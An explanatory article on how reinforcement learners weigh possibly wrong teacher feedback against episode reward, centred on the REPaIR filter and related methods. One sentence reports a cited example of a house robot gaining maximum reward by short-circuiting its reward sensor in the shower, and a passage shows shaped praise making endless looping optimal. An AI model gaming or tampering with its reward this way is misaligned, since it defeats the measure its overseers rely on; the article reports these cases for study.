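# Checking human feedback against cumulative reward: trust scores for teachers in reinforcement learning

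## Why would a learner doubt its teacher, and what can it check the teacher against?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. In interactive reinforcement learning, the program also gets feedback on its actions from a teacher, which may be a person, another program or a sensor. Any of these can be wrong, so some methods give the learner a trust score, a number for how much it should rely on a teacher or on a single piece of feedback. One way to calculate the score is to compare the feedback with how well the task went.

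*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, describes a robot arm that had to learn to grasp a cup on a table, with a camera and object-recognition software as its teacher. The robot received positive feedback when its gripper moved closer to the cup and negative feedback otherwise. Sometimes the arm blocked the camera's view, so the software couldn't find the cup and a good move could receive negative feedback. In early tests, the gripper hid the cup completely in 25% of its positions and partly in another 12.5%. Changes in the indoor lighting caused more errors.

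### The cup task in the terms of reinforcement learning

A state is the learner's current situation. For the cup robot, it is the gripper's position on a 4-by-4 grid above the table, so there are 16 states, and in four of them the arm completely hides the cup. In each state the robot can take one of five actions, which are moving in one of the four cardinal directions or reaching down to attempt a grasp. A state and the action taken in it form a state-action pair, and the camera gives its feedback on these pairs.

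An episode is one attempt at the task. Here it ends when the robot attempts a grasp or has taken 16 actions. After each action, the task returns an environment reward of +100 for a successful grasp, −10 for a failed grasp or for running out of actions, and −1 for anything else. The robot uses its gripper to detect whether a grasp succeeded. If the fingers close all the way, they are holding nothing and the grasp has failed. This signal does not depend on the camera.

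The cumulative reward, or episode total, is the sum of the environment rewards in one episode. An episode with three moves and a successful grasp totals 97, one with ten moves and a successful grasp totals 90, and one with an immediate grasp at empty air totals −10.

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions in each state. Many algorithms build it from Q-values. The Q-value of a state-action pair is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give the standard update, known as Q-learning, which the learner applies after every action:

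$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves at each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learner mostly picks actions with high Q-values, but sometimes tries others to explore.

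The reward for grasping the cup spreads backwards through the robot's Q-values one step at a time. The robot used $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose all Q-values start at zero. The first successful grasp raises the value of grasping above the cup to 100. The move that brought the gripper there still has a value of −1, because the robot updated it before the grasp. When the robot repeats that move in a later episode, the move's value rises to −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. The move before that needs yet another visit to reach 79.1.

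### Why a teacher helps when there is already a reward

Value usually spreads slowly when the reward is sparse, meaning that it is informative only at rare events such as reaching the goal. Knox and Stone (2010) give chess as an example in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. A typical reward function gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a stalemate or for any move before the end, however good or bad. The learner has to work out which of its moves were responsible for the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) list it in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* among the main reasons for bringing in human teachers.

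Designers could avoid the problem with a denser reward that marks progress at every step. But a dense reward is hard to write, as Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out, whereas almost anyone can define a sparse one. Feedback can supply the information that a sparse reward lacks. In the cup task, every move short of the grasp earns a reward of −1, whether it is towards the cup or away from it, but the camera's feedback distinguishes good moves from bad ones immediately.

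Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and environment reward as poor in information but flawless. They call the reward flawless only in the sense that it defines good behaviour in the task, so it cannot be wrong within that task. Their earlier results fit this description. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, programs that learned only from people's feedback did well within a few episodes. Many programs that learned only from the reward were slower at first but later overtook them. A learner that has a reward function also needs less data from people, as *CueLearner* (2025) notes.

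Teachers can give several kinds of signal. In evaluative feedback, the teacher judges an action the learner has already taken, usually as good or bad, as the cup camera does. In action advice, the teacher suggests which action to take next, such as "move left". Najar and Chetouani use "guidance" for signals about future actions and "feedback" for signals about past ones. They warn that the literature uses these words loosely, and that some papers count evaluative feedback as a kind of advice.

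A preference is a statement that one of two behaviours is better. The teacher typically watches two short clips of the learner and picks the better one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a well-known system that used clips of one to two seconds and needed human judgements on as little as 1% of the learner's actions. However, a preference between clips doesn't identify which action made the better clip better. Pairwise preferences now dominate the training of language models on human feedback, according to Metz and colleagues.

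Evaluative feedback is easier for a learner to check than advice. Feedback comes after the action, so the learner can wait to use it until the outcome of the episode is known, whereas advice comes before there is any result to check it against.

### A fixed level of trust: Policy Shaping

The simplest way to allow for a fallible teacher is to assume a fixed error rate. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) does this with a parameter $C$, called the consistency of the feedback, which is the probability that a "right" or "wrong" from the teacher agrees with the best policy. $C$ is 1 for a flawless teacher and 0.5 for one who flips a coin.

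The rest follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that before any feedback an action is as likely to be good as bad. A good action then draws "right" with probability $C$ and "wrong" with probability $1 - C$, and for a bad action the two are swapped. If each label is an independent piece of evidence, a "right" and a "wrong" on the same state-action pair cancel out, and only the difference matters. With $D$ for the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones,

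$$P(\text{action is good}) = \frac{C^{D}}{C^{D} + (1-C)^{D}}$$

If $C = 0.8$ and a teacher has approved an action two more times than they have disapproved of it, then $D = 2$ and the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With $D = -2$ it is about 0.06. At $C = 0.5$ the probability is always one half, so the feedback has no effect. Below 0.5, the formula treats approval as evidence against the action and disapproval as evidence for it, so a reliably wrong teacher is as useful as a reliably right one if the learner has an accurate value for $C$.

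The learner multiplies this probability by the one its own Q-values assign to the action, then rescales so that the probabilities of all actions sum to one. Suppose its Q-values give going left a probability of 70% and going right 30%, but the teacher has approved of right twice and disapproved of left twice. With $C = 0.8$, the learner goes right about 87% of the time. The feedback changes which actions the learner tries but not its Q-values, so the reward still determines what it finally learns.

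Griffith and colleagues tested Policy Shaping on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher that used hand-labelled best actions. With perfect feedback on every action in Pac-Man, Policy Shaping gained 0.77 of the maximum possible reward over a learner without feedback, compared with 0.58 for the best of three rival methods. In Frogger, the gains were 0.45 and 0.16. With feedback on half the actions and $C = 0.8$, Policy Shaping still led in Frogger, but a rival method did better in Pac-Man, gaining 0.25 compared with 0.13.

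In all these runs the learner had the correct value of $C$. Griffith and colleagues also tested incorrect values. When the true value was 0.8 and the learner assumed 0.55, it gained almost nothing from the teacher. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but the researchers warn that too high an estimate can in general lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. They acknowledge that a static $C$ may be insufficient for real people and suggest estimating it during learning.

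### Policy Shaping with real people

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). Each volunteer watched the same videos of Pac-Man being played and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. For each volunteer, the learner then played 1,000 games using that person's feedback as a fixed data set. The researchers set $C$ to 0.7 for everyone. For comparison, they built a simulated teacher from a policy that always wins.

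The learner scored higher with human volunteers than with the simulated teacher, although the researchers had expected the opposite. On one board, its average score was 426 with no teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers. On the other, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

The simulated teacher had learned one way of winning, whereas people recognised many. It marked every departure from that way as bad, including moves that led to a win by another route. So even a teacher built from a perfect player gave wrong feedback in states with more than one good move, though its feedback was correct when only one move would escape the ghost.

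The volunteers gave no feedback about 30% of the time. Treating this silence as approval improved the scores, even for volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. The experimenters are cautious about this finding because the moves in the videos were better than random, so a learner that approved of all of them would have improved anyway.

### Influence that fades: TAMER+RL

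Knox and Stone took a different approach in their 2010 paper, which built on TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a system that learns to predict a person's feedback for any state-action pair and picks the action with the highest prediction. TAMER ignores the environment reward, but TAMER+RL restores it and uses the predicted feedback as temporary help.

They compared eight ways of combining the two on Mountain Car. In the most effective one, the learner adds the predicted feedback, times a weight, to each Q-value when it chooses an action. In another, the learner takes the action with the highest predicted feedback with some probability and otherwise uses the Q-values to choose. Both methods multiply the teacher's influence by 0.98 after every episode, so it halves about every 34 episodes and almost none remains by the end of a 500-episode run. With feedback models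 from two different trainers, both methods earned more total reward over the run than the reward-only learner.

Fading makes the harm from a teacher's mistakes temporary, because in the long run the reward alone shapes the policy. But the schedule is the same for an excellent teacher and for one who presses buttons at random, so, as Kessler Faulkner and colleagues object, it gives less weight to good feedback as well as bad. It also gives the teacher the most influence at the start, when the learner has the least experience to check the feedback against.

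A later version, from Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), lets the teacher's influence vary from state to state so that trainers can step in at any moment. The learner keeps a running record of where it has recently received training, gives the teacher more weight in similar situations, and lets that weight decay elsewhere. In the paper's illustration, the measure of recent training is 0.9 for a situation close to that training and 0.05 for one far from it. Because the measure tracks recency rather than accuracy, a trainer who has just taught one part of the task badly gains the most influence there.

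### Errors that depend on the state

Policy Shaping requires a figure for how good the teacher is, and TAMER+RL does not estimate one. In practice, nobody can supply this figure in advance for a new user or a camera in a new room. A single figure would also misdescribe many teachers, because their accuracy varies with the situation. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give the example of a person who does not understand a robot arm's joint limits. This person's feedback is sound over most of the workspace but wrong near the limits, where they recommend efficient paths that the arm cannot safely follow. Similarly, a vision system that recognises separate objects may fail when two are close together.

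Errors of this kind are especially harmful in the Policy Shaping formula because it counts each label as independent evidence. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person who misjudges a state-action pair once may well misjudge it again. Suppose the cup robot is in a position where its arm hides the cup, and it makes the correct move there five times but receives negative feedback each time. Then $D = -5$, and with $C = 0.8$ the formula puts the probability that the move is good at about one in a thousand. The learner becomes almost certain that a correct move is wrong because the camera repeated a single mistake.

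Both older ideas are still in use. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) simulate advisers whose accuracy is fixed at 1.0 or 0.9 for the whole task. Their learner stores the advice and reuses it with a probability that starts at 80% and decays. Other recent work treats human error as less uniform. *GAINS* (2026), which covers people who take control from a robot during training, attributes inconsistent interventions partly to fatigue. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes methods that treat a teacher's mistakes as local failures and look for where they occur.

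To find such places, the learner needs something to compare the feedback with. One candidate is its own Q-values, and Knox and Stone mention a method by Mohan Sridharan that gives the teacher more weight the more its feedback agrees with them. Early in learning, however, the Q-values are mostly guesses, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the feedback is right. The reward after each action is no better in a sparse task, since the cup robot gets −1 whether its move is good or bad.

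The episode total does differ between good and bad attempts, and in the cup task it comes from the gripper, so it stays accurate when the camera is blind. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues built their feedback filter, REPaIR, on this comparison, which requires a correct reward function. But the total covers a whole episode, while a piece of feedback covers one action within it. If a robot makes three good moves and then closes its gripper beside the cup, it ends with −13, and that total applies to the good moves as much as to the bad grasp.

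## How are episode totals turned into a trust score?

One failed attempt can make several good moves look bad. REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources) reduces this problem by storing, for each action the learner has tried in a given state, the highest total reward of any episode that included that action. A good move first tried in a failed attempt starts with a low stored total, but the total rises as soon as the learner repeats the move in a successful attempt. REPaIR compares these totals with the teacher's feedback, then passes each piece of feedback on to the learning algorithm, reverses it or drops it.

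### A formal model of wrong feedback

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after each action, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor. Their version, the Imperfect Feedback MDP, adds two functions. $F^*(s,a)$ is the correct feedback on action $a$ in state $s$, and $F(s,a)$ is the feedback that the learner receives. Correct feedback is higher for actions that the best policy favours, and the reward function determines which policy is best. A corruption function $\Gamma$ connects correct and received feedback:

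$$F(s,a) = \Gamma\big(F^*(s,a)\big)$$

$\Gamma$ represents the teacher's errors, so for a perfect teacher it leaves the feedback unchanged. REPaIR tries to recover the correct feedback from the received feedback by estimating an inverse, $\Gamma'$.

The researchers adapted this model from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), where the errors affect the reward instead of the feedback. In one example from that paper, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The corruption function in that paper depends explicitly on the state, because a sensor can fail in the shower and work elsewhere.

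Kessler Faulkner and colleagues write $\Gamma$ as a function of the correct feedback alone. Read literally, this rules out the errors they study. If all feedback is either positive or negative, such a function can keep the labels, swap them or make them all the same, but it must do the same thing in every state. The cup camera's errors occur mainly where the arm hides the cup. The paper's examples all involve errors that vary in this way, so $\Gamma$ presumably depends on the state and action as well.

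The learner cannot undo this corruption from the camera's labels alone. When the arm hides the cup, the camera gives negative feedback both for moves towards the cup and for moves away from it, so the label doesn't distinguish between them. The learner could work out the correct feedback from accurate Q-values, but once it has those, it has learned the task and no longer needs the teacher. This leaves the environment reward, which Kessler Faulkner and colleagues treat as the only ground truth available during learning.

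### From an episode to a trust score

During an episode, REPaIR lists each state, the learner's action there and the feedback on that action. It also adds up the environment rewards. When the episode ends, REPaIR goes through the list and looks up the record for each entry, $R_{\max}$. If the new total is higher than the record, it replaces it. REPaIR then calculates where the record lies between the lowest and highest records in its table:

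$$x = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a) - \min R_{\max}}{\max R_{\max} - \min R_{\max}}$$

The trust score $t$ is $x$ if the feedback was positive and $1 - x$ if it was negative, so it lies between 0 and 1. Praise for an action is credible if the action has been part of one of the best episodes, and criticism is credible if even the action's best episode was poor.

Two thresholds, $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$, turn the score into a decision. If $f$ is the teacher's feedback, +1 for good and −1 for bad, the learning algorithm receives

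$$f' = \begin{cases} f & \text{if } t \ge t_{\max} \quad \text{(keep)} \\ -f & \text{if } t \le t_{\min} \quad \text{(invert)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \quad \text{(discard)} \end{cases}$$

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues reason that an action that has led to one of the higher totals so far should not be catastrophic. A high $x$ therefore means that the action is compatible with a good outcome, but not necessarily the best action available.

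An earlier method, *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016), used a very similar table to choose actions. The table stored the highest return the learner had ever obtained after each action in each state, and the learner picked the action with the highest entry. On five Atari games, this method learned faster at first than the deep reinforcement learning methods in the comparison. Best-ever results can therefore be informative early in learning, when a feedback filter is most useful. However, the entries never decrease, so a single lucky result stays in the table. Blundell and colleagues warn that this way of updating the table is therefore unsuitable for highly random environments.

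The two tables also differ in that episodic control counts only the rewards that follow an action, while REPaIR counts rewards from the whole episode. If the cup robot wanders for ten moves and then grasps the cup, episodic control stores 100 for the grasp and REPaIR stores 90.

REPaIR needs little memory because it stores one number per entry. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues contrast this with Sridharan's method, which must store several complete policies. REPaIR also works with a single teacher, unlike methods that detect a faulty sensor by comparing it with other sensors.

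### A worked example: filling two bins

Most of the REPaIR experiments use a simulated task in which the learner has 16 objects and must put four in bin one and two in bin two. A state is the contents of the two bins. At each step, the learner can add an object to either bin, remove an object from either bin, or end the task. These actions have deterministic effects. Ending the task with the right contents earns +100, ending it with the wrong contents earns −10, and every other action earns −1. If the learner has not ended the task within 100 actions, the episode stops with a reward of −10.

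A perfect teacher in this task praises the learner for adding an object to a bin that has too few, for removing one from a bin that has too many, and for ending the task when both bins are right. It criticises everything else.

The best possible episode consists of six placements and a correct ending, for a total of −6 + 100 = 94. The worst episode runs to the 100-action limit and totals about −110. A learner that adds and removes objects 60 times before ending correctly wastes 54 moves and gets 100 − 60 = 40.

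Suppose the records in the table run from −110 to 94, a range of 204. An action with a record of 94 has $x = 1$, and one with a record of −110 has $x = 0$. For an action whose best episode is the 60-move solution,

$$x = \frac{40 - (-110)}{94 - (-110)} = \frac{150}{204} \approx 0.74$$

If the teacher praised this action, the trust score is 0.74. If the teacher criticised it, the score is 0.26.

The thresholds $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ depend on the learning algorithm behind the filter. For Policy Shaping, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set them to 0.05 and 0.35. For TAMER-P, the version of TAMER+RL in which predicted feedback is sometimes used to pick the action, they are 0.05 and 0.85. For TAMER-W, the version that adds predicted feedback to the Q-values, they are 0.0 and 0.95.

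| Best total | Feedback | Trust score | Policy Shaping | TAMER-P | TAMER-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | praise | 1.00 | keep | keep | keep |
| 94 | criticism | 0.00 | invert | invert | invert |
| 40 | praise | 0.74 | keep | discard | discard |
| 40 | criticism | 0.26 | discard | discard | discard |
| −110 | praise | 0.00 | invert | invert | invert |
| −110 | criticism | 1.00 | keep | keep | keep |

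All three filters treat the extreme cases alike, but only Policy Shaping's filter lets through the praise with a trust score of 0.74. On this scale, TAMER-P's filter keeps praise for an action only if the action's record is at least 64, which means the learner has finished correctly within 36 moves. TAMER-W's filter requires a record of at least 84, or a correct finish within 16 moves. Policy Shaping's filter requires only −38, which even some failed episodes reach.

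For example, if the learner ends the task immediately with both bins empty, the total is always −10, so $x$ is 0.49. A teacher who mistakenly praises this gets a trust score of 0.49, and one who correctly criticises it gets 0.51. Both scores are above 0.35, so the Policy Shaping filter keeps the feedback in either case, as it does whenever $x$ is in the middle of the range. The filters for TAMER-P and TAMER-W discard both the praise and the criticism, so those learners get no help from the teacher on this action.

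Kessler Faulkner and colleagues say the thresholds depend on the task and the learning algorithm, but not on how often the teacher is wrong. They do not explain how they chose the values. For the physical robot, they changed Policy Shaping's thresholds to 0.0 and 0.95, so the filter inverted feedback only at the exact ends of the scale and kept it only near them.

The scale changes as the learner improves. If the 60-move solution is the best episode so far, 40 is the highest record in the table. Praise for an action in that episode then has a trust score of 1 and criticism has a score of 0, so all three filters keep the praise and invert the criticism. When the learner later finds a six-move solution that does not include this action, trust in the praise drops to 0.74 and the TAMER-P filter starts to discard it.

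The published algorithm updates trust scores only for entries in the episode that just ended, so a score can be out of date until the learner returns to that state and repeats the action. After the first episode, all the records are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero, and the algorithm has no step for this case.

### One record or two for each action

The paper is inconsistent about how REPaIR organises its records. The update step indexes them by state, action and feedback, so praise and criticism of the same action have separate records. But the trust formula indexes them by state and action only, as if praise and criticism shared one record.

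Sharing one record between praise and criticism makes no difference if a teacher always gives the same feedback on an action in a given state. But a camera-based teacher in changing light might praise a move in one episode and criticise it in another. Suppose the episode with praise totals 94 and the one with criticism totals 40. With a shared record of 94, the criticism has a trust score of 0, and all three filters turn it into praise. With separate records, its score is 0.26, and all three filters discard it.

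*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) adapts the score for teachers who suggest actions. Its method stores one record for each pair of state and suggested action. Because a suggestion is neither positive nor negative, the adaptation does not settle which version of REPaIR is right.

### Why the filter uses totals and leaves the reward alone

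Kessler Faulkner and colleagues compare feedback with episode totals because a high immediate reward does not always lead to the highest total, particularly when rewards are sparse. In the bin task, only the correct final action earns a positive reward, so checking feedback against immediate reward could confirm praise only for that action.

Totals also spread information to earlier actions quickly. After a perfect seven-action episode, all seven actions have a record of 94, whereas Q-learning would need more episodes to pass the value of the ending back to the placements.

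REPaIR changes the feedback but never the reward. Many older methods instead converted feedback into extra reward, which is called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They work as if each state had a height, and the learner gained reward for going up and lost the same amount for going down, so a round trip earns nothing extra. Other additions can make a worse policy optimal, unless further assumptions about the task hold.

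Griffith and colleagues point out that feedback from a fallible teacher need not have this form. Suppose a teacher in the bin task correctly praises putting an object in an empty bin, but also praises taking it out again, and each piece of praise adds 10 points to the reward. Solving the task directly would earn 94 points plus 70 for seven pieces of praise, or 164. Moving one object in and out until the time limit would earn about 890, so the best policy under the altered reward would be never to finish.

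Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose Policy Shaping, TAMER-P and TAMER-W because these algorithms avoid this by using feedback only to choose actions.

REPaIR also needs a reward that feedback hasn't altered, because it checks the feedback against the episode's total reward. If praise added to the reward, an episode with more praise would have a higher total, which would then make the praise look justified and the teacher reliable.

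### What inversion adds

REPaIR inverts some of the feedback with a low trust score, though discarding all of it would be simpler. The reason is the same as for Policy Shaping with $C$ below 0.5, where the learner benefits even from a reliably wrong teacher. But REPaIR can reverse the feedback on one action and keep the rest, while Policy Shaping with such a $C$ reverses everything the teacher says.

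In the hidden-cup example, it makes a large difference whether the filter discards mistaken labels or inverts them. Five mistaken criticisms led Policy Shaping to assign a correct move almost zero probability of being good. Suppose that move has since been part of the best episode so far, and the filter now processes five such criticisms. The probability that the move is good is 0.5 if the filter discards them, the same as with no feedback, and 0.999 if it inverts them.

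The camera would have criticised any move in that position, so the new information came from the reward and not from the camera's label. If praise and criticism share a record, the filter keeps praise and inverts criticism for an action with the highest record, so the feedback is always positive, and it does the reverse for an action with the lowest record. The teacher's opinion affects the result only between these extremes. Inversion is therefore partly a faster way to spread the reward, because one very good episode becomes positive feedback on every action in it that the teacher comments on.

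Methods without a task reward can invert feedback only if the teacher's errors are consistent. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) object to filters that only discard feedback, because these lose information that inversion could recover. They instead use preferences alone to estimate a trust value between −1 and 1 for each teacher, and a negative value reverses all of that teacher's preferences. In simulations with three reliable teachers and one who systematically preferred the worse behaviour, the reliable teachers ended with an average trust of about 0.84 and the fourth with about −0.84. When the fourth teacher reversed only a quarter or half of their answers, their trust ended near zero or slightly above it, so the method gave their answers little weight. REPaIR can extract a consistent label even from a teacher who answers at random, but only if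 the action's record is at one end of the scale.

The REPaIR paper does not compare inversion with a version of the filter that only discards. The closest test, in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is for preferences. *RIME* checks each preference against a reward model that the learner built from its teacher's preferences. Its filter also has two thresholds. It keeps labels that fit the model's prediction well enough, flips those to which the model assigns a probability below one in a thousand, and drops the rest.

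Cheng and colleagues tested this filter in two versions, one that only dropped labels and one that also flipped some. In a simulated task where a robot arm presses a button, flipping raised the success rate from 51.4% to 80.0% when 30% of the labels were wrong, and from 96.9% to 99.9% when 10% were wrong. In a simulated walking task, it raised the average episode total from 693 to 741 with 30% wrong and from 842 to 909 with 10% wrong.

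Each average comes from five runs, and the standard deviation was close to 30 percentage points in the button task with 30% wrong labels. Flipping also worked less well without the lower threshold, when the filter kept all the labels it did not flip. In that case, the success rate in the button task with 10% wrong labels fell slightly, from 92.7% to 89.8%.

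## Does filtering feedback this way improve learning?

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR in simulation and on a robot. In simulation, it usually helped when the teacher was wrong in most states, but it slowed learning more often than it sped it up when the teacher was right in most states. The robot test was too small to show a difference.

### The simulated teachers

The simulations used the bin task, which has 153 states, one for each possible pair of bin counts. For each type of teacher, the researchers randomly chose 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the states to receive correct feedback. Every label was either good or bad, so the remaining states received the opposite of the correct label.

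Each run lasted 100 episodes, and the researchers averaged results over 30 trials for each type of teacher. They scored a run by the area under its learning curve, which is roughly the total reward across its episodes. A learner that solves the task early therefore scores higher than one that solves it late, even if both end up equally good.

All three base methods have a parameter for trust in the teacher, such as $C$ in Policy Shaping. With REPaIR, the researchers fixed this parameter at 0.8. Without REPaIR, they tried ten values for each method, from 0.1 to 1.0 for the TAMER methods and from 0.01 to 0.99 for Policy Shaping. The ten values represent the choices a designer might make without knowing how good the teacher is.

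The table gives results for four of the six levels of feedback quality. Each cell lists how many of the ten settings did significantly worse than REPaIR, about the same, and significantly better.

| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 4 |
| 40% | 8 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
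| 100% | 3 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 / 3 |

REPaIR did best at 40%, where it beat 80% of the TAMER-P settings and all the TAMER-W and Policy Shaping settings. With perfect feedback, it lost to 50% of the TAMER-P settings, 60% of the TAMER-W settings and 30% of the Policy Shaping settings. A filter can't improve perfect feedback, and REPaIR discards or inverts some of it.

### What the headline figures count

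Kessler Faulkner and colleagues summarise the simulation results as 83.33% for both TAMER-P and TAMER-W and 100% for Policy Shaping. Each percentage is the share of the six feedback levels at which REPaIR matched or beat most of the ten settings, not a gain in reward. Any difference that was not statistically significant counts as a match. REPaIR met this standard at all six levels with Policy Shaping, and at every level except perfect feedback with both TAMER methods.

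This is a low bar. TAMER-P passes at both 60% and 80%, although at each level REPaIR beat none of the ten settings and lost to four. A non-significant difference over 30 trials also doesn't show that two methods perform equally well. If REPaIR had to significantly beat more than half of the settings, it would pass at three of the six levels with each method.

The researchers conclude that REPaIR matches or improves expected performance when feedback quality is unknown. But expected performance is an average, which a count of wins can't measure because it gives a small gain the same weight as a large loss.

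### Bad teachers and good teachers

Three methods, six levels and ten settings make 180 comparisons. REPaIR was significantly better in 93, significantly worse in 45, and not significantly different in 42. The results depend heavily on how often the teacher's feedback was correct. REPaIR was significantly better in 67 of 90 comparisons and worse in 11 when feedback was correct in 40% of states or fewer, but better in only 26 and worse in 34 when it was correct in 60% or more.

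Policy Shaping accounts for 16 of those 26 wins, and most of the 16 were probably easy. REPaIR beat five of its settings at 60%, five at 80% and six at 100%. Five of Policy Shaping's ten settings have $C$ below 0.5 and so reverse the teacher's feedback, which is a bad idea when the teacher is mostly right. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues found that the base methods did best when their trust matched the quality of the feedback, so these five were probably among the settings REPaIR beat at each level. A designer who expected the teacher to be right more often than wrong would not have chosen any of them.

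The researchers also compared REPaIR with plain Q-learning, which has no teacher. When feedback was correct in 80% or 100% of states, REPaIR outperformed Q-learning with all three feedback methods: TAMER-P, TAMER-W and Policy Shaping. At 60%, it did so only with TAMER-W and Policy Shaping. The researchers report no advantage at 40% or below.

REPaIR's strong results at 40% show that it reduced the harm from a bad teacher, but a learner that ignored the teacher did not do significantly worse. The ten settings did not include this option because the researchers left out any equivalent to Q-learning.

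At 0%, every label is wrong, so the learner only has to reverse them. Policy Shaping with a low $C$ does this from the first episode, which probably explains the four settings that beat REPaIR at this level. REPaIR has to wait for episode totals, and it did not get enough from this teacher's feedback to beat a learner with no teacher.

### A puzzle in the Policy Shaping results

The Policy Shaping results at 40% and 60% teacher accuracy are hard to reconcile. In the method's formula, reversing every label has the same effect as replacing $C$ with $1 - C$. A learner with $C = 0.3$ and a teacher who is right in 40% of states should therefore do as well, on average, as a learner with $C = 0.7$ and a teacher who is right in 60%. The ten settings of $C$ are symmetrical around 0.5, so their average performance should be the same at both accuracy levels.

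REPaIR beat all ten settings at 40% but only five at 60%, which is surprising because it beat Q-learning at 60% but not at 40%. One possible cause is luck in which states received the wrong feedback. An error one step from the goal does more damage than an error in a state the learner rarely visits. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues don't state whether they drew new states for each of the 30 trials. If they drew them once per level, their best results depend on a single arrangement of errors.

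### How the design affects the results

In the TAMER methods, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues reduced the teacher's influence by only 0.01% per episode, which leaves 99% of it after 100 episodes. Knox and Stone's original schedule would leave about 13%. A TAMER learner with a bad teacher therefore kept following that teacher until the end of the run. This may explain some of REPaIR's advantage at the lower levels, and TAMER with the original schedule would have been harder to outperform.

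REPaIR also has its own settings. The researchers chose its thresholds separately for each base method, and the experiments don't measure how much a poor choice would harm learning. The unfiltered methods ran with ten settings, good and bad, while REPaIR ran with one chosen configuration.

The random placement of errors is another limitation, because real errors tend to cluster, as the cup camera's did. Scherf and colleagues gave volunteers a misleading impression of how a robot should sort objects, and their advice was wrong more often about which box to use than about how to pick an object up. A learner misled in one state can get good feedback in the next if errors are scattered, but if they cluster, it may have to get through several states in a row with misleading feedback before an episode goes well enough to lower the teacher's trust score.

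### The robot test

The cup task tested REPaIR on feedback errors that the researchers had not introduced themselves. The robot learned with each method in five runs of 40 episodes. The researchers compared Policy Shaping combined with REPaIR against plain Policy Shaping at $C = 0.8$, which follows the camera's feedback, and at $C = 0.2$, which reverses that feedback.

The average area under the learning curve was 1788.3 with REPaIR, 1680.2 with $C = 0.8$ and 1026.7 with $C = 0.2$. The differences were not significant ($p = 0.44$). If the three methods were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 44% of the time.

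The gap of 108 between REPaIR and the trusting version is also small in practical terms. A successful grasp earns 110 points more than a failed one, so one extra success in 40 episodes would account for it. The larger gap to $C = 0.2$ mainly suggests that reversing the feedback of a camera that is usually right is a mistake. The robot test had no run without a teacher, so it can't show whether the camera's feedback helped, with or without the filter.

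Software gave the feedback in both the simulations and the robot test. The robot results show that REPaIR can run on a physical machine with a noisy sensor, but they are not evidence about human teachers.

### Later work

There appears to be no published replication of REPaIR or direct comparison with a later filter. The closest test is of LUNAA, a method for action advice by Scherf and colleagues that uses REPaIR's rescaled best total as one sign of bad advice. In a small simulated grid world, they gave the agent wrong advice in one state. With a version of LUNAA that checked both episode totals and whether the advice was consistent, the agent learned faster than one without advice when the wrong suggestions varied, but slower when the teacher kept repeating the same one. The second result is more informative about REPaIR because a consistency check can't catch a repeated mistake, so LUNAA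 could detect it only from the episode totals.

Two of REPaIR's developers later worked on another feedback filter, CLEAR. *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* reports that CLEAR matched or beat learning without a teacher in every case tested. The REPaIR experiments don't establish the same for REPaIR.

The same two researchers also took part in a study with a better measure of expected performance. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz used neural networks to extend Policy Shaping to tasks with too many states to list in a table. Their learner controlled a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. They averaged the reward over 100 random combinations of the method's settings, so large gains and losses counted for more than small ones.

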